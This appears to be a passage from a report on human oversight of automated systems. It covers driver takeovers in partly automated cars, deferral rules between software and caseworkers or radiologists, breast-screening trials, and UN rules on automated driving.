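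Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With no help from a driver, its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that a second automatic system would have been a better backup than the operator was that night.

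### What happens in customers' cars

Most drivers of partly automated cars are ordinary owners who haven't had the three weeks of training Uber gave its operators. If they supervise well, these cars should crash less often than similar cars without the automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute and its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), have looked for this difference.

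According to Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes*, claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings than for those without. Nissan's partial automation brought no further benefit. Among BMW and Mini vehicles from 2013 to 2017, automatic braking cut such claims by 13%, and partial automation again added no statistically significant reduction.

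IIHS acknowledges that those claims data don't show whether the automation was in use or what kind of road the car was on, so low-speed bumps could hide a benefit on motorways. Its researcher Jessica Cicchino therefore compared police-recorded crashes. Nissans with partial automation crashed less on motorways and similar roads, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom use it, so the drivers or the cars may have differed in some other way. The result doesn't support a maker's claim that supervised automation prevents crashes, though it doesn't prove that partial automation is useless, and both systems are now old.

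Automatic emergency braking may do better than partial automation because it doesn't change what the driver does. It acts only at the last moment, and de Winter and colleagues point out that nobody presses the accelerator and trusts it to keep them safe. Partial automation controls steering and speed for long periods and leaves the driver to supervise, which is the job people do worst.

US regulators are also investigating a newer system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), whose drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has escalated one investigation, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. That investigation began after crashes in which the feature did not alert drivers to take control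 in fog and other poor visibility. A second covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the feature. More than a dozen crashes and fires followed, with nearly two dozen injuries.

Some investigations have found no serious problem with the automation. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In the Texas crash that Condon describes, a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving feature was on, but NTSB investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A crash like that would count toward N, the harm from handoffs in the harm-rate formula, if the car had been driving safely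 until he intervened.

None of these investigations gives a value for r. The 58 incidents don't include cases where a driver stopped the car from running a red light, so nobody can tell from them whether drivers catch half of such errors or 99%. To estimate r, a regulator would need manufacturers to report successful interventions as well as crashes.

### Should designers skip the middle?

If people can't rescue a machine that almost always works, designers could avoid building one that depends on being rescued. Under the "cliff-edge" principle that Young and Stanton (2023) propose in *To automate or not to automate*, a person would stay in active control until automation can do the whole task. Instead of selling each intermediate level of automation as soon as the technology allowed it, makers would use the same sensors to help the driver. For example, a car that can measure the distance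 to the vehicle in front could warn a driver who gets too close, without taking over the accelerator.

The insurance findings fit this advice, since emergency braking reduced claims and partial automation had no clear further effect. But Young and Stanton required "perfect reliability" for full automation, whereas a safety target allows some harm. They also expected that cars would need a human fallback for several more decades. Waymo's taxis already drive without one within a limited operating domain, and Teoh and colleagues found that their crash rate is well below that of human drivers. The principle is more useful if a designer applies it to one operating domain at a time.

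Young and Stanton also acknowledge models that count against waiting, in which cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years if makers introduce them early. Skipping the intermediate levels of automation spares customers from supervising a nearly perfect machine, but test operators, like the one in Tempe, still have to do it.

Defenders of partnerships reply that designers can keep r high by monitoring drivers, training them and planting test failures. The evidence for monitoring depends on what the system measures. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, describes a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, and he ignored its warnings. An eye-tracking camera would be harder to ignore if the car slowed whenever the driver looked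 away for too long. It would probably have detected the Uber operator watching her phone. But a camera can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it, so the maker still has to test whether monitored drivers catch more failures.

Training has a better record in aviation than on the road. Young and Stanton accept that pilots' rigorous training may offset some of the harm automation does to their performance. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allow. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. But training mainly improves what people do once they have noticed a problem. The Uber operator in Tempe looked away even though the company had trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies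 that stepped into the road.

Planting failures addresses inattention more directly. Airport security systems, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test the screeners. A company could test the people reviewing a software agent's work in the same way, by adding a few false invoices to the payments awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. This measures r and gives reviewers a reason to keep reading. The company has to keep planting errors, because if it stops after the test, errors become rarer and r may fall below the measured value.

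Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people who worked with a computer did worse, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Planted invoices avoid some of this problem if the reviewers know that the company, rather than the agent, wrote them. Testing drivers is harder, because a carmaker can't safely plant a real failure on a public road. It would have to use a simulator or a test track, where drivers expect something to happen.

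A designer can therefore justify pairing a person with a highly reliable machine if tests show that these measures keep r high enough. Without such tests, the cautious choice is to keep the person active or to wait until the software can meet the target alone.

### When the law requires human oversight

Some laws require a person to oversee AI whether or not anyone has measured r. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws.

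The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028, so a provider needs to check which date now applies to its system.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rescue probability. A company could give a caseworker a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and still not know whether the caseworker catches one wrong decision in ten or nine in ten. People can also know about a bias and still give in to it, particularly when they have hundreds of cases to get through.

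In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and let them blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong. Banks and colleagues are similarly concerned that drivers may end up with little control over the car and all of the responsibility for it.

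A supporter of Article 14 could answer that the word "effectively" gives regulators grounds to demand proof, and that a weak check is better than none. The second point holds only if the check doesn't become an excuse for using worse software. If an agency accepts a system with twice the error rate because a caseworker will review its decisions, the caseworker has to catch half of the errors just to make up for it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. A benefits office could test that oversight by giving caseworkers a batch of past decisions with known errors, under their normal workload, and counting how many they correct.

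## Setting the target for a partnership

A benefits office that knows how many errors its caseworkers catch still has to decide how many it will accept from the caseworkers and the software together. When the software decides some cases and passes the rest to people, which is known as deferral, that total is the joint error rate:

Joint error rate = k × (software's error rate on the cases it keeps) + (1 − k) × (people's error rate on the cases it refers)

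Here k is the share of cases the software keeps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working alone get 4% of cases wrong and the software alone gets 5% wrong. The software keeps the 60% of cases it is most confident about, so k = 0.6, and gets 0.5% of them wrong. People decide the other 40% and get 6% wrong, because those cases are harder. The joint error rate is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 6% = 2.7%, which is lower than the rate for either alone.

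A planner who knew only the people's average error rate of 4% would have predicted an overall rate of 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4% = 1.9%. If the target were 2%, the planner would approve a design that makes 35% more errors than the target allows. To avoid this mistake, the office can run the software over past cases whose correct answers it knows, and count how often its staff went wrong on the ones the software would have referred. The result is still an estimate, since people may work differently when every case they get is hard.

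The result also depends on where the office sets the threshold. The table below splits the same cases into fifths by the software's confidence. The averages are still 5% for the software and 4% for people.

| Fifth of the cases | Software's error rate | People's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Second | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Hardest | 19.0% | 7.0% |

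Moving the threshold one fifth at a time gives these results:

| Share the software keeps | Cases left for people, per 10,000 | Error rate on kept cases | Error rate on referred cases | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | – | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 6,000 | 0.25% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 4,000 | 0.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 1.5% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
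| 100% | 0 | 5.0% | – | 5.0% |

If the office starts from full automation and refers the hardest fifth of cases to people, it removes 380 software errors per 10,000 cases and adds 140 human ones. Referring the next fifth removes 90 and adds 100, so the office would pay people to look at 2,000 more cases and end up with 10 more errors.

With a joint target of 3%, the office could keep either 60% or 80%. To choose between them, it needs a way to weigh errors against people's time.

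### Chow's rule

The classic method, Chow's rule (1970), is to refer a case to a person when the expected loss from the software's error is greater than the loss from asking. If c is the loss from asking, as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision, the software decides only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the software must be more than 80% sure. It would then decide the case whether it was 88% or 96% sure.

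If a wrong decision costs the benefits office £100 and a caseworker's review costs £2, c is 0.02. The software's errors cost an expected £1 or less per case in the easiest three fifths of cases, £4.50 in the next fifth and £19 in the hardest fifth. Under Chow's rule, the software therefore decides the easiest 60% of cases and refers the rest to a caseworker.

The cost of asking can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that allows for this, which would suit a hospital where a second opinion costs more at night. One kind of error can also be worse than the other. Suppose that missing a cancer is as bad as 2,000 unnecessary readings and a false alarm is as bad as 20. The software should then clear a scan only if the probability of cancer is below 1 in 2,000, and call the woman back without asking anyone only if it is above 95%. It should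 send all other scans to a radiologist.

Chow also found that referrals bring diminishing returns. The first referrals remove many of the software's errors, and later ones remove fewer because the software was already likely to be right about those cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to referrals equals the threshold.

All of this assumes the software's probabilities are accurate. If it reports 99% confidence on cases where it is right only 95% of the time, the office skips a £2 review on cases that cost an average of £5 each in errors. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly off. Probabilities that were accurate in testing can also become inaccurate in use. *Diagnostic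 accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography software ran on live cases at 12 British screening sites, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

### Learning to defer

The £2 in the example covers the caseworker's time but not the caseworker's mistakes. In the second-hardest fifth of cases, people err 5% of the time, so a referral costs £2 + £5 = £7, while the software's errors cost £4.50. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.02, the office would pay for these cases to be reviewed by someone more likely than the software to be wrong. In the hardest fifth, a referral costs £9 and saves £19. Once the office counts both sides' errors, it should let the software decide 80% of cases.

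Researchers call the more general approach learning to defer. The developer trains the software on past cases along with the decisions people made on them, so that it learns where people tend to go wrong as well as where it does. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as the average, over all cases, of

(1 − d) × [software wrong] + d × [person wrong]

where d is 1 if the software refers the case and 0 if it keeps it, and each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This is the joint error rate. The rule that minimises it is to refer a case when the person is at least as likely as the software to be right. If people's time has a price, the person has to be better by enough to justify it.

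People can do better than the software even when it makes the best possible use of its data. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who can read the patient's medical records while the software has only the chest X-ray.

A simple way to build such a system is to train the software as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how this can fall short, using a toy example with two groups of cases in which the person is good at the larger group. A simple model trained for overall accuracy will mostly fit the larger group too, where the person needs no help. Training the model and the referral rule together lets the model fit the smaller group instead. A buyer who set a minimum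 accuracy for the software alone might reject this model, even though it and the person would be more accurate together.

In practice, data about the people is hard to get. Most past cases have a decision from only one member of staff, and some staff have decided few cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) deals with this by training one model for the whole team that takes into account who is deciding. A referral rule based on last year's caseworkers may also be wrong for a team that has since lost its most experienced members, so the office has to keep measuring both error rates.

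### Why "better than a person alone" is too weak a target

In many partnerships, unlike at the benefits office, the software gives advice on every case and a person makes every decision. Makers of such systems often compare how well the person does with and without the software, but a pair that does better than the person alone can still do worse than the software alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference expressed in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

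The outcome depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
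|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, so the partnership would easily meet a target of "better than a person". But it made errors on 31% of the reviews, compared with 27% for the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

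Newer experiments show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. Human–AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, pairs did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments will have used models weaker than today's. As models improve, the AI will be better than the person at more tasks, and pairs have done worst on tasks of that kind.

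*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

People working with a strong model sometimes outperform the model alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o by itself. The researchers attribute this to skill at getting useful answers, checking them for errors and relying on them to the right degree. People may need feedback to learn this skill. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found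 that most hadn't told participants how their decisions turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results than either partner achieved alone when participants also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This is only a correlation, but telling reviewers which of their past decisions were wrong is easy to try.

A partnership's joint error rate should therefore be no higher than that of the better partner working alone. In the benefits example, that limit is 4%, so the 3% target is stricter. An office may have good reasons to keep people involved even if the partnership misses this limit, such as a law that requires it or errors that its accuracy measure leaves out. But it should know how many extra errors it is accepting.

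These averages aren't evidence against deferral, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. Dividing the work was also associated with better results in the 2026 analysis, although the researchers caution that other features of those experiments could explain this.

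### What happened in breast screening

Breast screening has the best evidence on dividing cases, and the studies differ in who reads the scans that the software considers low-risk.

The simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* left those scans to the software. Its main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites whose images the developers had not used for training. A single radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers (the sensitivity) and correctly passed 93.4% of the healthy women (the specificity). The software alone was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. Dividing the cases between the radiologist and the software raised sensitivity to 89.8% and specificity to 94.3%, with the software correctly clearing 63.0% of the examinations.

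The researchers also tried other thresholds, and three of their settings show the trade-off:

| Examinations the software correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 44.5% | 91.8% | 92.6% |

The settings also differ in how readily the software raised an alarm, so the changes aren't due to the clearing threshold alone. The middle setting beats the radiologist on both measures, while each of the other settings does better on one measure and worse on the other.

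The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident verdict, including false alarms. Like the Norwegian triage study, it counted only cancers that the screening programme had found. The software's maker, Vara, funded the study.

A later version of the software went into routine use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged some examinations as normal, and if a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, it displayed a warning to prompt another look. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. The warnings led to 204 of the cancer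 diagnoses.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose which examinations to read with the software, rather than having them randomly assigned. Some used it for the scans tagged as normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction is less reliable than random assignment.

The software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them. They found about one cancer per 7,700 of these examinations in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group. The gap may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their cases. It could also mean they looked less carefully at scans with the tag, which would be a form of automation bias.

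Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. The time saved would be proportionally smaller, because radiologists already read these scans quickly. The scans made up 59% of the examinations in the AI group but only about 46% of the work, going by average reading times.

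MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, did assign its 105,934 women at random. The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, along with marks on suspicious areas in the higher-risk scans, and made every decision. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the group with the usual two readers.

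A higher detection rate can include slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. Their rate is close to a joint error rate, because it counts cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers than with two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not show that the software reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity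 was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial also had an early safety check, described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers could stop the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding no more than 3 cancers per 1,000. The clinic normally found about 5, so detection could have fallen by almost 40% without reaching that limit. Such a limit can help stop a trial that is going badly, but it is too lenient as a target for routine use.

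At that check, radiologists had found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. A Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot removed the radiologist from low-risk examinations. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that radiologists read only about a third of the total. According to cancer.fr (2026), the workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the clinics also called back 14.8% more women, which exceeded the study's limit. We can't tell from the higher detection rate how many cancers were in the scans that nobody read.

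### Should people and software have separate roles?

Eric Topol, a cardiologist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, argue that radiologists and software should stop working on the same task side by side. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." Radiologists who never see the software's opinion can't wrongly accept or reject it.

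Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes three ways to divide work between software and radiologists. The software could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or the radiologist could read the scan first and leave the software to draft the report. The informatics leaders prefer a third arrangement, in which some cases go to the software alone, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. They don't think complete automation is the best solution, and they want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programmes and publish the results.

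One objection is that radiologists may learn to use the advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or stopped checking. Rejections would fall in either case, so a hospital would need to compare the radiologists' decisions with the patients' true diagnoses to tell which happened.

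Another is that somebody has to answer for the result. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* notes that radiologists remain legally responsible and that their work includes combining the images with everything else known about the patient. The software may also sort a difficult case into the wrong group. Dividing the roles avoids confusion over whom to trust, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that mistake.

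The MASAI trial partly supports each side. The software's scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each case, but the radiologists also saw the scores, and false alarms did not increase. The trial therefore gives little reason to hide the scores from radiologists.

A two-year trial may also miss some effects. If software takes the easy scans, trainee radiologists will see far fewer normal ones. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls for research on long-term training and on how well the whole team performs, rather than the software alone.

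### A separate target for the cases nobody checks

A partnership that lets software decide some cases alone needs one target for the joint error rate and another for the error rate on the cases the software keeps, because the first can fall while the second rises. When the benefits office raises the share of cases its software keeps from 60% to 80%, the joint error rate falls from 2.7% to 2.6%, but the error rate on the kept cases triples from 0.5% to 1.5%. Per 10,000 cases, the number of errors that no caseworker has a chance to catch rises from 30 to 120. The 2,000 newly kept cases account for 90 of those errors, since the software is wrong on 4.5% of them.

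If the office limits the error rate on the cases the software keeps to 1%, the software can keep only 60% of cases, even though keeping 80% would halve the caseworkers' load. The office could also limit the error rate in the least certain group of cases the software keeps, because many easy cases can make the overall error rate low even when that group's rate is high.

The limit has to specify which errors count. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports on the 70% of Norwegian examinations that the software rated least suspicious. They contained only 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or one in about 6,700 examinations. But they also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If both kinds count, the software would have passed a cancer in about one of every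 970 examinations.

The radiologists had also cleared those 625 women, so 107 is the better estimate of the harm from removing the radiologists. The total, 732, is the better estimate of how many women with cancer the software alone would clear. A screening programme should set a limit for each number and refer more scans to radiologists if the software exceeds either limit, even when the joint error rate is on target.

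## Designing the handoff to a person on the spot

A car that hands over to its driver keeps moving while the driver puts down a book, works out what is happening and takes the wheel, whereas a scan can wait for a radiologist. The designer has to decide when the car should request a handover, how it can detect that the driver is ready, and what it does if the driver doesn't respond.

### One handoff, step by step

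UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets the rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature that drives a car along a motorway. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h under these rules while its driver reads emails on the central screen. The approved stretch of road ends ahead, and the car's map shows where.

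1. Before making any request, the car checks that someone could answer it. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car also needs at least two recent signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it loses those signs, it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it asks them to take over.
2. The car issues the takeover request, using a visual signal along with a sound or vibration, and the emails disappear from the screen. Because it can foresee this limit, it must ask early enough to stop before the end of the approved road if the driver does nothing.
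3. After four seconds at most, the car escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
4. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car checks that they are attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, before it gives up control.
5. If nobody responds, the car switches on its hazard lights and begins a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, unless it has a severe fault.

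The car therefore needs enough road for the ten seconds and for the stop that follows. These distances are rounded to the nearest five metres:

| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 165 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 265 m | 85 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 165 m | 525 m |

A map can show the end of an approved road 525 metres ahead, but a car's sensors may not recognise a stationary lorry at that distance. When a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or swerve by itself. The driver therefore doesn't count as a safeguard against sudden hazards, and the car hands off only at limits it can foresee or cope with for ten seconds.

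### What Regulation 185 adds

UN Regulation 185, which covers automated driving in general, is not yet in force. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vehicle security company's summary of the regulation, describes features that work without a "fallback user" and features that rely on one, who must take over when prompted. The car must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If they are missing or do not respond, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's term for a safe stop. The regulation is therefore stricter than SAE International's definition of Level 3, which allows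 a car that cannot always stop safely by itself.

Regulation 185 also leaves more for the maker to prove. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, Japan's representative said that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

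Several governments want the handoff rules to be more specific. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council put forward a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

- The car would escalate its warnings if the driver was not re-engaging as expected, and would suspend any entertainment it provides as soon as the handoff began. Regulation 157 already has similar rules.
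- A driver would count as ready only if they were physically able to reach the controls, had looked at the relevant areas and had responded appropriately to the request.
- The car would give up control gradually as the driver took over, and could take some back if the driver's inputs were making it unsafe.
- If there was too little time for a handoff, the car would go straight to a safe stop.

The gradual transfer could reduce harsh steering and braking by drivers under time pressure. The last amendment would stop a maker from relying on a driver who has no realistic chance of responding. These are all still proposals, and the working group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft changes.

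### Fixed or adaptive time budgets

Mercedes gave its drivers a fixed ten seconds to take over. An adaptive system would instead set the time for each handoff by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while they did a memory task. Seven seconds before it would reach a crash blocking the lane, it signalled them to take over. Each person did this nine times, with varying amounts of traffic and task difficulty.

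Nobody crashed, so the experiment shows how smoothly people took over but gives no useful estimate of the rescue probability. In heavier traffic, drivers braked and steered harder and felt less safe, even with the same seven seconds. Results were best when drivers had five or six seconds left after taking control.

The researchers also asked people how much time they would have liked, and derived a rule from the answers. Under this rule, the car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver expected to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to need five would get 10.30.

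This rule came closer to the drivers' preferences than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. That is a weak test, because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, and a fixed allowance of eight or nine might have done just as well. The rule also has an odd step, where a driver expected to need 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less than one expected to need 3.0.

A more serious problem is that every driver in the experiment had the same time budget, so those with five or six seconds left were the ones who had taken over within one or two. They may have done well because they were quick and alert, in which case giving a slow driver the same time after takeover might not produce the same result. Researchers would have to vary the budget to find out, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants never experienced an adaptive budget.

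Predictions can also be wrong. If the predicted takeover time is two seconds but the driver has dozed off and needs seven, the rule leaves 1.35 seconds to avoid the obstacle, while a fixed ten seconds would leave three. For foreseeable limits, Regulation 157 already requires more than ten seconds. The adaptive rule gives more than ten only when the predicted takeover time exceeds 4.7 seconds, so most drivers would get less time than they do now. A carmaker could use predictions to give drivers more time than the legal minimum, for example in heavy traffic or when the driver seems drowsy, but never less.

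Drivers who get a longer warning take over with more time to spare. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling*, a simulator study that gave warnings of four to ten seconds, cites earlier evidence that each extra second of warning adds only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time.

Based on the figures in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), the driver has the other 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to steer or brake.

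### When the car should ask

The end of an approved road is certain long before the car reaches it, but many other limits are not. For example, a car approaching roadworks may detect faint lane markings from 500 metres but be unable to determine whether it can follow them until it is 100 metres away. Waiting until then to request a takeover leaves the driver too little time, but if the car requests one whenever there is a slight chance it will be needed, most requests will be unnecessary.

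Each needless request is a handoff that could go wrong, so it adds to N in the harm-rate formula. Drivers also learn from needless requests that a request seldom matters, so they respond more slowly or ignore it.

The designer therefore has to choose a threshold for how likely a failure must be before the car asks the driver to take over. The table compares three thresholds for a car that meets 20 dangerous limits per million miles and cannot stop by itself. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that one needless request in 10,000 leads to a crash.

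| Threshold | Needless requests per million miles | Dangerous limits announced in time | Requests answered in time | Crashes from limits | Crashes from needless requests | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 14 of 20 | 95% | 6.7 | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 18 of 20 | 95% | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Low | 10,000 | 19 of 20 | 80% | 4.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

With the low threshold, the car makes a needless handoff request about once every 100 miles. If drivers still answered 95% of requests, the total would be 2.95 crashes, about the same as with the medium threshold. The lower response rate almost doubles that total. A maker that tests the software and the drivers separately would miss this, so it needs to measure how people respond after weeks of use at the chosen request rate.

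One way around the dilemma is for the car to give advance notice when it first detects that a handoff may be needed, and to request the handoff only when the need is more certain. One of the proposed amendments to Regulation 185 would allow this by making clear that such a notice does not start the handoff. But the driver has to notice it. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) released a peppermint scent either with an audible request or about three seconds before it. Drivers reported smelling it in 8 of 13 trials when it came with the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when it came earlier. Technical problems left just 33 usable trials, including those without scent, so the study cannot show which timing is better.

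### Where the car stops

If the car can stop by itself, an unanswered takeover request need not end in a crash. But the car may stop in a live motorway lane, where drivers behind it do not expect a stationary vehicle.

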